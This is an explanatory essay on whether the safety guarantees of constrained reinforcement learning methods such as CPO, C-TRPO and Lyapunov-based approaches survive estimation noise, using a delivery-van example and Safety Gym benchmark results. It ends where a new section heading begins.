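# Do the safety guarantees of constrained reinforcement learning survive estimation noise?

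## Constrained reinforcement learning, noisy cost estimates and what a guarantee can promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that represents harm or risk, and a limit that the cost must not exceed. The program must find the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among the promising uses.

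Many constrained reinforcement learning algorithms come with a proof that the cost limit holds, or nearly holds, during training or at the end of it. The proofs are mostly about true averages, which nobody can observe. In practice the algorithms use estimates from a limited number of trials, so much of their practical value depends on how much of the proof still applies to those estimates.

### The constrained Markov decision process

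Suppose a delivery company trains software to drive its vans. The software follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the current situation (traffic, position, parcels left). The reward is one point per parcel delivered, and the cost is one point per minute a van spends blocking a cycle lane. Each shift is an episode, and a policy's expected cost is its average total cost per shift over all the shifts it could produce, across every mix of weather, traffic and addresses. The company sets the cost limit at 25 minutes per shift. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is 25 or less, and its slack is the limit minus its expected cost. A policy with an expected cost of 18 has a slack of 7.

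The task is to maximize J_R(π), the expected total reward of a policy π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) is the policy's expected total cost and d is the limit. Researchers call a sequential decision problem of this form a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the CMDP as the de facto standard for defining which policies are acceptable.

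The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty for each blocked minute from the reward. A company can decide on a limit of twenty-five minutes a shift, but to set a penalty it would have to know how many parcels a blocked minute is worth. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer has no way to convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the program learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the program may learn nothing.

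Some proofs, such as the one in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), concern a discounted cost, in which later steps count for less and less. Benchmarks usually set the limit on the undiscounted total cost per episode. A theorem and an experiment in the same paper can therefore be about different quantities, even without estimation noise.

### What a limit on an average permits

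A feasible policy can still far exceed the cost limit in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well under a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. If costs are never negative, a mean of at most 25 does imply that at most a quarter of shifts can have a cost of 100 or more, but that is a weak assurance for the cyclists.

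Something like this happens in trained systems too. On a simulated task in which a robot pushes a box past hazards, Tetteh and Fleming measured a standard algorithm at a mean cost of 8, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 76. (It also earned a reward of about zero, so it was barely doing the task.)

Wachi and colleagues' survey also covers stricter limits than the one on expected cost. These include limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, on the total cost of every episode (with probability 1), and on the cost of each single step. The survey also uses the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore caps the chance of any unsafe step at 1%, but a limit of 25 gives no useful cap. Most of the well-known guarantees still concern the expected total cost,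 partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same methods handle both.

### What thirty shifts can establish

The company estimates the expected cost of its current policy by sending vans out for 30 shifts and averaging the blocked minutes. The gap between that average and the true expected cost is an example of estimation noise, the difference between a quantity the algorithm needs and the estimate it uses.

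Suppose the cost of a single shift has a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The standard error, which is the typical error in the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of shifts. For 30 shifts, that is 40/√30, or about 7.3 minutes.

These numbers are close to real practice. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, the limit was 25, and each update for the simpler robots used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. The standard deviation is an inference from results that Tetteh and Fleming report on a navigation task called PointGoal1. Three standard algorithms had mean costs of 47 to 52 and averaged 110 to 134 over their worst tenth of episodes. If costs followed a normal distribution, the standard deviation would be between 36 and 47.

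A policy with a true cost of 30 is five minutes over the limit. Its 30-shift average still comes out at 25 or below when the error is −5 or lower, which is about 0.68 standard errors below zero and happens about 25% of the time under a normal approximation. If an algorithm stays at a true cost of 30 for ten updates, with fresh shifts each time, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one average that looks feasible. Algorithms do stay near the limit, because more parcels usually means more bad parking. Maximising reward therefore pushes the policy towards a cost of exactly 25, where the estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the limit.

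Noise in reward estimates does less damage than noise in cost estimates. Improving a policy may only require ranking actions correctly, but keeping it within a cost limit requires knowing the actual cost. *COptiDICE* (2022), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, relies on this difference.

The usual remedy is a safety margin, meaning that the algorithm tightens the limit by some amount to allow for estimation errors. For a single update, 95% confidence requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or about 12 minutes. The company now accepts a policy only if its 30-shift average is 13 or less. Equivalently, it adds 12 to the average and compares this confidence bound (a number that lies above the true value with a stated probability) with 25. The policy with a true cost of 30 now passes about 1% of the time instead of 25%. However, an acceptable policy with a true cost of 20 passes only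 about 17% of the time, so the company forgoes much of the reward that the limit allows.

The normal approximation can understate the risk here. If a policy has a one-in-twelve chance of blocking the lane for an entire 480-minute shift and otherwise never blocks it, its true cost is 40 minutes per shift. About 7% of the time, a sample of 30 shifts will contain no bad one, so the average, the measured standard deviation and any margin computed from it will all be zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that assumes only that each shift costs between 0 and 480 minutes, covers such cases, but it requires a margin of about 107 minutes for 95% confidence in a single update.

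### Why the best-looking policy looks too cheap

So far the company has tested one policy that it fixed in advance. Training instead compares many candidate policies and keeps one that looks good, which introduces an error even when every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose three policies all have a true cost of 30 minutes, and the company estimates each from its own 30 shifts and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the three is too low on average, because the chosen policy is likely to be one that had a lucky month. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option should be expected to disappoint even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Its example, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options of equal value and errors with a standard deviation of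 one, and the option that looks best is overestimated by 0.85 on average. The errors for the van policies have a standard deviation of 7.3 minutes, so the chosen policy's cost is underestimated by about 6 minutes on average. Its estimated cost averages about 24 minutes, which is under the limit, though the true costs of all three policies are over it. With ten such policies, the average underestimate grows to about 11 minutes.

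The reason is that the lowest of several estimates never exceeds any one of them, so its average cannot exceed any of their averages. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes the opposite case for rewards, where the highest estimate is too high on average.

The direction of the effect is clear, but its size in a real training run is harder to determine. An update chooses among an enormous number of possible policies, which increases the effect, but neighbouring policies behave alike and share the same data, so their errors are correlated, which reduces it. A margin of 12 covers one policy chosen before looking at the data. To cover the winner among three, each estimate may fail only a third as often, which raises the margin to about 15.5. A cleaner fix is to run the winner for 30 new shifts, which give a fair estimate because they played no part in choosing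 it.

Fresh shifts are expensive, so many algorithms rely instead on a cost critic, a learned network that predicts the future cost of a situation or an action. The selection effect then applies to the critic's predictions, because an algorithm that looks for actions with low predicted cost will find those whose cost the critic underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how this error can accumulate. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, so an underestimate for one situation becomes the training target for the situations that lead to it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies such underestimates as a key factor in violations during training.

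### Errors that more driving does not remove

Sampling error shrinks slowly with more data, and halving it takes four times as many shifts. More data also reduces the part of a critic's error that comes from noise. But a critic can also be wrong because its network cannot represent the true costs, or because it learned from shifts that an earlier policy drove, and more shifts of the same kind won't remove those errors.

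The policy update is another source of error. To predict how a change in the policy will change its cost, many algorithms extend a straight line from the current policy, using the slope of the cost there. Achiam and colleagues do this in the version of their algorithm that they run, because the update their theorem covers is impractical for large networks. The true cost curves away from the line, and collecting more data improves the estimate of the slope without removing this error. Smaller steps reduce the error but slow down learning.

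A wrong model of the environment is more stubborn. If the company trains in a simulator where cyclists never swerve, more simulated shifts only give a more precise answer about the wrong city. Ray and colleagues expect that for problems centred on human behaviour, good enough simulators will be so hard to build that training will move into the real world, where each exploratory mistake counts. A model learned from real data can improve with more of it, provided that the truth is among the models it can express. Otherwise, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, stress, the model stays biased even with infinite data, and optimization will exploit the bias. They built a simulated version of refugee resettlement in which no way of assigning people to cities could beat a random one. Evaluation by a fitted model reported employment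 gains of around 60% all the same. Nor does it reliably help to choose the policy with a model from one half of the data and judge it with a model from the other half, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. (Driving 30 real shifts with the chosen policy escapes this problem, since no model stands in for the outcome.)

Last, the cost may misstate the harm. The company counts minutes in cycle lanes, so the software learns to park on the pavement, where the recorded cost is zero. If the company instead learns its cost function from residents' complaints, collecting more complaints will average out the noise in them but won't reveal harms that residents don't notice. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints merely move the problem of stating one's intentions from the reward to the cost. They answer that the methods that learn rewards from human data can also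 learn costs, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over from task to task better than a reward does. That seems right, but every confidence bound in a constrained algorithm still applies only to the cost as written down, so data from more shifts won't make the bound account for parking on the pavement.

### What a proof can promise

Researchers call the policy after a given update an iterate. Safety theorems in constrained reinforcement learning differ mainly in which iterates they cover.

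- Every iterate is feasible. No van ever leaves the depot under a policy whose true cost is above 25.
- Every iterate is nearly feasible, with an excess no larger than some formula allows. The theorem behind Constrained Policy Optimization is of this sort.
- The iterates are feasible on average over training, so that an update at 45 can be offset by another at 5. A stricter measure, strong violation, adds up the excesses and gives no credit for iterates below the limit.
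- The policy at the end is feasible. Training may have been as messy as you like.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that such criteria are "not interchangeable", which is easy to miss when an abstract says only that constraint violation is bounded. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note that a bound that lets violations cancel guarantees safety only for a mixture policy, which picks one of the training iterates at random. An equal mixture of the policies with true costs of 45 and 5 has a true cost of 25, so it is feasible, but the van still drives under the infeasible policy, the one at 45, on half its shifts.

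Each promise also comes either with certainty or with a stated probability. A theorem can normally offer certainty only if it assumes that the expected cost and its slope are known exactly. If the proof allows for estimates, the conclusion holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, treat two versions of the promise for the policy returned at the end. With high probability, its true cost is at most the limit plus a small ε under relaxed feasibility, and at most the limit itself under strict feasibility. For problems with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed version and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, where ζ is the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Their theory covers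 only problems small enough to list every situation in a table, and a van's problem is too large for that. Still, with 480 one-minute steps and a slack of at most 25, the strict formula gives at least about 369 times as many episodes as the relaxed one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A guarantee that covers every iterate must also account for the number of updates. Suppose training takes 1,000 updates and the company wants a 95% chance that none of them accepts an infeasible policy. A margin of 12 minutes gives 95% for each update taken singly, so if true costs are close to the limit, dozens of updates can be expected to fail. The standard tool here is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep that sum at 5%, each update may fail with probability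 0.005%. That takes 3.89 standard errors, a margin of about 28 minutes, which is more than the whole limit. An average would have to be below zero to pass, and blocked minutes cannot be negative, so the company would accept no policy at all. An exact calculation for 1,000 fully independent errors would give nearly the same margin, so the result owes little to the union bound. Training for less time doesn't help much either. The runs of Ray and colleagues with the simpler robots, at 10 million steps, come to about 333 updates and would still need a margin of about 26 minutes.

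Collecting about 170 shifts per update instead of 30 would bring the margin back to 12, but it would raise the total from 30,000 shifts to 170,000. That may be tolerable in a simulator.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. It requires three groups of estimates to be accurate and allows each group to fail with probability at most δ/3. By the union bound, all three are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case every policy the main algorithm executes is safe. However, the main algorithm runs only after an estimation phase in which any policy may be unsafe. For that phase, the proof only limits the total violation to the number of episodes times the worst possible violation in one episode. To avoid such a phase, an algorithm needs a safe starting policy that is known to have slack before training, when there is no data to estimate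 from.

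## Constrained Policy Optimization: the theorem and the algorithm that is run

A safe starting policy ensures safety only for the first batch of shifts. At every later update, the company must use data from its current policy to decide whether a different, untried policy will stay within the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, addresses this problem with a bound on how much the costs of two similar policies can differ. It was the first general-purpose method for constrained reinforcement learning that could train neural networks and came with a guarantee about the policy produced by each update.

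### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

CPO uses cost advantages. An action's cost advantage is the extra future cost expected if the software takes that action now and then returns to its usual policy, compared with following the policy all along. If stopping in the cycle lane at a busy junction leads to three more blocked minutes than the policy averages from that point, its cost advantage there is 3. In any one situation, the advantages of the policy's own actions average to zero.

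Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 gives the difference in their costs exactly:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × (the average cost advantage of the actions π′ takes, over the situations π′ visits)

γ is the discount factor, so a cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a cost now, and 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the steps (100 if γ is 0.99). The advantages are for π, so the company can estimate them from shifts its vans have already driven. But the average is over the situations that π′ would lead to, and no van has followed π′ yet.

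Achiam and colleagues therefore average over the situations that π visits and bound the resulting error. The error depends on how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each situation, and on how much any one situation can matter. They prove that the absolute differences in visiting frequencies, summed over all situations, are at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, where the distance in one situation is half the sum of the absolute differences. They bound the second factor by ε, the largest average cost advantage of π′ in any situation, in absolute value. Multiplying these two bounds by the 1/(1 − γ) in the identity gives an error of at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average distance.

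Earlier bounds of this type used the largest distance between the policies in any situation, so using the average distance is an improvement. However, ε is still a maximum over every possible situation, including ones that no van has met, so a batch of shifts is not enough to determine it.

### The safe update and the looser one

The bound leads directly to an update that never breaks the limit. The algorithm picks the candidate with the best predicted reward (less a similar penalty), provided that

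predicted cost + K√D ≤ d

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and K collects the constants from the error bound. The left side is never below the candidate's true cost, so a candidate that passes is feasible. The current policy always passes its own test, so the update never runs out of options as long as the first policy was feasible.

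This is the strongest safety result in the paper, but Achiam and colleagues do not use it because the steps would be too small. With γ at 0.99, K is about 14,000 times ε. If ε is 1 and the current policy has a slack of 7, even a candidate with no predicted change in cost must stay within a divergence of about 0.00000025. They allow a divergence of 0.01 in their experiments, which is about 40,000 times as large.

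The update they adopt drops the error term and caps the divergence instead. It maximizes predicted reward subject to a predicted cost of at most d and a divergence of at most δ. The policies within the cap form the trust region, and δ is the step size. The predicted cost may now lie exactly on the limit, and the prediction may be wrong by as much as the bound allows. Proposition 2 of the paper gives the result for the next iterate:

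J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

The excess does not accumulate across updates, because each update compares the predicted cost with d afresh. The proposition also holds when the current policy is slightly infeasible, as long as some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit.

### How much excess the proposition allows

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, which is the cost of blocking the lane at every step forever. The proposition therefore rules out nothing once ε is above about 0.07, or about 0.054 with a limit of 25. A single situation is enough to bring ε to 0.07, if the new policy is seven percentage points more likely than the old one to choose an action there that adds one unit of future cost.

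The paper's experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the multiplier to about 5,600. In one task, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up, and the map has eight bombs. An episode's cost therefore cannot exceed 8, so the bound is uninformative for this task once ε exceeds 0.0014. Taking smaller steps helps only slowly, because the excess falls with the square root of the step size.

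All of this holds even without estimation noise, but it doesn't mean that CPO actually exceeds the limit by such amounts. A worst-case bound has to cover problems where a slight change of policy greatly changes the outcome, such as a van that turns left instead of right and spends its shift in a street with no legal parking. Most updates in most problems probably don't have such large effects. But if that is why the actual excess is small, it is due to the problem, and the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

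### What the program substitutes

Proposition 2 concerns a policy that solves the trust-region problem exactly, using the exact cost of the current policy, its exact cost advantages and the exact frequencies with which it visits each situation. The program that Achiam and colleagues run has none of these. It makes the following substitutions:

- It runs the current policy for a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps and estimates the cost, the slopes of reward and cost, and the curvature of the divergence from that batch. For a humanoid robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, a batch is only 50 episodes. A learned cost critic helps to estimate the advantages.
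- It replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
- It solves part of the resulting problem with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that avoids inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter of the network.
- It then runs a line search, which shrinks the proposed step until the sample estimates of predicted cost and divergence satisfy their limits.
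- If no policy in the trust region seems able to meet the limit, it takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves in the direction that reduces the estimated cost fastest.

The line search is a weak safety test because it never runs the new policy. It checks the policy against the same batch that selected the step direction, so the optimizer's curse applies. The recovery step depends on the estimated cost, so the program may skip a necessary recovery when the batch underestimates that cost. Proposition 2 also does not cover an iterate produced by a recovery step, because that iterate does not solve the trust-region problem.

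Proposition 2 has no term for estimation error. If the program's figure for predicted cost is too low by e, the new policy's true cost can be as high as d + e plus the permitted excess. Part of e comes from estimating the current policy's average cost, where the error was typically about 7 minutes for the vans. The rest comes from errors in the cost advantages, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). If the advantages are too low by 0.05 on average, the predicted cost is too low by 5 when γ is 0.99 and by 10 when it is 0.995.

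Achiam and colleagues ran into this kind of error. On the more complex robots, one setting of their advantage estimator substantially overestimated how steeply the cost changes, and the algorithm took unsafe steps, presumably because small corrections removed less cost than predicted. They fixed the problem by trying three values of the setting and keeping the best one. This is ordinary good practice in machine learning, but it meant that they had to see training runs go wrong first.

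### Cost shaping and the original experiments

"Constrained Policy Optimization" proposes a safety margin, called cost shaping, to offset approximation and sampling errors. At each step, a small learned network estimates the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The algorithm adds this probability to the true cost and constrains the resulting shaped cost instead. Since the added probability is never negative, keeping the shaped cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it. The shaped cost also gives the algorithm some warning before an unsafe state, when the true cost is still zero.

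The margin from cost shaping does not depend on the size of the estimation noise, unlike the 12 minutes that the van company adds to its average. A batch half as large would need a wider margin, but cost shaping would not provide it. The margin also depends on what the network has learned so far. If the network assigns a probability near zero to a danger that the robot has rarely met, cost shaping adds almost no margin against that danger.

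The experiments used three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In the Gather task, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. Achiam and colleagues trained every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather, with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

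The experiments mainly compared CPO with primal-dual training, which penalizes cost by a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that weight gradually as the cost moves above or below the limit. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at each update. It approximately enforced the limit in all five cases and tracked it almost exactly for the point mass. Primal-dual training usually ended with a feasible policy but often over- or under-corrected during training. With the ant in Circle, it stayed close to the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier adjusted. A very high initial multiplier prevented violations for the point mass but considerably reduced the reward.

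Except for the point mass in Gather, these graphs plot the shaped cost, since that is what the algorithm constrains, so the true cost was lower than the curves. But each curve is an average over seeds, so when a curve lies on the limit, half of the individual runs could be above it at any given update. A note over the graphs in Achiam's doctoral thesis reads "closer to the limit is better", which makes sense as a standard for efficiency but is an odd one for safety.

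In a separate comparison that does use the true cost, shaping generally improved compliance, and Achiam and colleagues conclude that it almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. They found CPO nearly compliant even without shaping. This is decent evidence that the method worked on these tasks, but there were only a handful of them, and the researchers had tuned an estimator setting on those same tasks. In the thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that a later and harder benchmark, Safety Gym, exposed the limits of CPO and prompted a move to Lagrangian methods. Achiam adds that even Safety Gym can only test whether a learning procedure is well designed, and is no use for judging the safety of a system meant for deployment.

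### Lyapunov functions: a budget for every situation

CPO places one limit, d, on the expected cost of a whole episode. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, turn it into a separate limit at every state. They start from a feasible policy, in practice the previous iterate, and construct a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that here assigns each state a cost budget. The budget at the start of the episode is at most d. At every state, the cost of the present step plus the expected discounted budget at the next state must not exceed the current budget. A policy that meets this condition everywhere has an expected discounted cost of at most d, because the starting budget bounds the sum of all its costs.

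In the version for neural networks, the algorithm spreads the current policy's slack evenly over the steps. With a slack of 7 and a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy may add 0.07 to the expected future cost in each state. But the slack is an estimate. If the true slack is zero and a batch with unusually low costs makes it look like 7, the algorithm still allows the increase of 0.07, and the new policy can stay within the limit for each state and still violate the constraint.

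The original theory, published by Chow and others in 2018, applies to finite problems with a known model. For neural networks, they claim safety at every update while "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation", and they add a safeguard step that reduces the cost when an iterate exceeds the limit. One version of their algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters and, to make this practical, replaces the separate limits in each state with a single limit on their average over sampled states. They show that this gives CPO's linearized constraint, so CPO without its line search is a special case. The other version keeps the separate limits and changes each action by the smallest amount that satisfies a linear approximation to the limit in that state.

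On simulated robot tasks with 10 seeds each, both versions quickly brought the cost below the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline wavered around it. A navigation task with noisy sensing and movement was harder. The cost there was the energy of collisions, and every algorithm they tested, including their own, settled above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and the randomness of the problem, and partly to a limit that was too strict. That last explanation is a little awkward, as the purpose of a constrained method is to respect the limit that the designer sets. (One of the policies later drove a real robot 500 metres through an office and avoided both people and fixed obstacles. It also wobbled in a way that it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.)

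### Projecting back to the limit

CPO needs its recovery step when an iterate is too far over the cost limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by splitting the update in two. The algorithm first takes the best reward step in the trust region, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer method, describes this as a simpler update that enforces feasibility only after the reward step. Enforcing feasibility second does no harm in itself, because the algorithm never runs the intermediate policy.

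Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as Proposition 2 when the current policy is feasible. When it is infeasible, a case that CPO leaves to its recovery step, they prove a looser bound in which δ grows by an amount proportional to the square of the current excess. The proof requires the set of feasible policies to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two feasible policies is also feasible. They acknowledge that this may fail for the real constraint, and they rely on small steps to keep the linear approximation accurate.

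The proof also assumes that the current excess is known. The program uses an estimate of it directly in the projection and does no line search afterwards. If the estimate is 5 too low, the projection stops at a policy whose predicted cost, calculated with the true excess, is 5 over the limit.

In tests on robot and traffic-control tasks, with five runs per task, Yang and colleagues report on average about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward than the best existing methods. They used a step size of 0.0001 for every algorithm, a hundredth of that in the original CPO experiments. With the discount factor and ε held fixed, this makes the permitted excess ten times smaller. Some violation remained, slightly more in the traffic tasks, where they attribute it to complex behaviour and a non-convex feasible set.

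### Moving the limit into the trust region

The cost constraint in CPO has no effect until an update is about to cross the limit, so nothing slows a policy down on its way there. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, hold this and noisy cost advantages responsible for CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. (They also write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with infinite samples. That is true of the safe update nobody runs. The looser one can exceed the limit by the amount in Proposition 2 even then.)

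Milosevic and colleagues' algorithm, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance. It adds a term that goes to infinity as a candidate policy's expected cost approaches the limit, so no infeasible policy lies within a finite distance of the current one. If the starting policy were safe and every update were solved exactly, no policy would violate the limit. But as they explain, nobody can compute this update, because the distance depends on the expected cost of the current policy, which can only be estimated, and on that of the candidate, which has not been run. They add that estimation errors may push an iterate out of the feasible set, where the distance is undefined.

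The abstract nevertheless describes the method as "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training". The theorem behind this shows that an idealized process, in which the policy changes continuously rather than in discrete updates, never leaves the feasible set if it starts there. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a parametrization that can express every policy, and exact costs and gradients. Milosevic and colleagues infer that C-TRPO's iterates will also stay feasible if the trust region is small and the advantage estimates are accurate enough. They don't specify how accurate the estimates must be, and they leave the finite-sample analysis to future research. For the update that the program approximates, they prove a bound of the same form as Proposition 2, with a somewhat smaller step size.

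The new distance should still make the algorithm less sensitive to noise. With the settings used in the experiments, the approximate update lets the predicted cost rise by at most √(2δ × slack). If noise makes the slack look four times its true size, the permitted rise only doubles. CPO, by contrast, could use up all of the apparent slack in a single update if the trust region is wide enough.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with 5 seeds and 10 million steps per run. They recorded strong violation, the summed excesses over training. The results for the three related methods are as follows (the first four tasks involve navigation and the last four involve running under a speed limit):

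| Task | CPO | Projection-Based CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,674 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,626 |
| CarButton | 6,067 | 7,334 | 6,300 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 4,060 | 1,466 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 1,423 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 56 | 186 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,142 | 81 | 105 |
| Ant | 1,324 | 251 | 244 |

C-TRPO has less violation than CPO on six of the eight tasks, but the difference is tiny on PointGoal and PointPush, and its total violation is above zero on every task. The large gains are mostly on the running tasks. Projection-Based CPO also does much better than CPO on those tasks, though it earns only about half as much reward with the ant and the HalfCheetah, and it does worse than CPO on three of the four navigation tasks.

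Some of the recorded violation may be estimation error. Researchers estimate each iterate's cost from episodes and add up only the amounts above the limit, so even a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit will accumulate some violation. With the van company's standard error of 7.3 minutes, such a policy would add about 2.9 minutes per update on average. This error can't explain the differences between algorithms that stay equally close to the limit, but it makes the absolute totals hard to interpret.

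Milosevic and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by adding random errors of increasing size to C-TRPO's cost estimates on the ant task. Strong violation rose with the size of the errors, which supports the concern that estimation noise is the theory's weak point. When the estimated cost goes over the limit, C-TRPO falls back to minimizing cost alone until the estimate is below 80% of the limit. This fallback reduced violations for both C-TRPO and CPO, but it begins only after an iterate looks infeasible.

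CPO guarantees that each new policy exceeds the cost limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², provided that every cost and advantage is exact and the program solves the trust-region problem exactly. At common settings, this bound can be larger than the largest possible cost. The guarantee does not cover policies that the program computes from samples.

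## Safety Gym and later benchmarks: violations measured during training

CPO's theorem does not cover the program people run, so only experiments can show how well that program respects a cost limit. The 2017 experiments used five combinations of robot and task. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a much larger test bed, with a paper by Ray and colleagues. Achiam, the CPO paper's first author, co-wrote the Safety Gym paper.

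### Eighteen environments and three measures

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The robot is Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. It has to avoid obstacles such as hazards (circles it must not enter), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 environments. The layout changes every episode, so a program cannot succeed by memorising a route.

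Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The cost limit of 25 therefore allows unsafe contact in up to 2.5% of steps.

Ray and colleagues propose three measures. The first two are the policy's average reward and average cost per episode at a given point, usually the end of training. The third is the cost rate, the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps. If the cost rate is at most 0.025, the average training episode was within the limit. They prefer the cost rate to a sum of the amounts by which costs exceeded the limit, because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. They concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Like the weaker theorems about training, the cost rate lets an update with an average cost of 5 per episode offset one with an average cost of 45.

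To average over environments, they divide each result by that of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends. The Lagrangian versions of both use primal-dual training, the main alternative to CPO in the 2017 experiments. These are the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training:

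| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues call this surprising, and it contradicts the 2017 comparison. With Doggo, CPO's excess was 1.07 times that of PPO, which had no information about cost.

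The Lagrangian methods were safer but earned less reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05. A robot that hardly does its task also meets few hazards, so a low cost by itself is weak evidence that an algorithm can do a job safely.

The evidence is also limited. The researchers used three random seeds (independent training runs) per environment and tuned each class of algorithm by hand. They left out cost shaping, CPO's learned safety margin, so the results do not show how much of the excess it would have removed.

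### Where CPO's error came from

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. CPO limits a predicted cost, and the results indicated that it kept the predicted cost within the limit. In the 2021 thesis, Achiam therefore surmises more specifically that the prediction was wrong.

Noise in the measured cost of the current policy is unlikely to be the main reason. The error is typically about 7 for a batch of 30 episodes, but the estimate is too high as often as too low and each update draws a fresh batch, so the noise would leave the policies scattered around 25. A lasting excess suggests that the cost reductions CPO predicted repeatedly failed to occur. The straight-line approximation, the cost critic and the use of the old policy's data could each produce this result, and the thesis does not identify which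 contributed most.

Lagrangian methods also use approximations, but they have a form of feedback that CPO lacks. The penalty keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, regardless of what the last update was supposed to achieve.

### Setting the limit below zero

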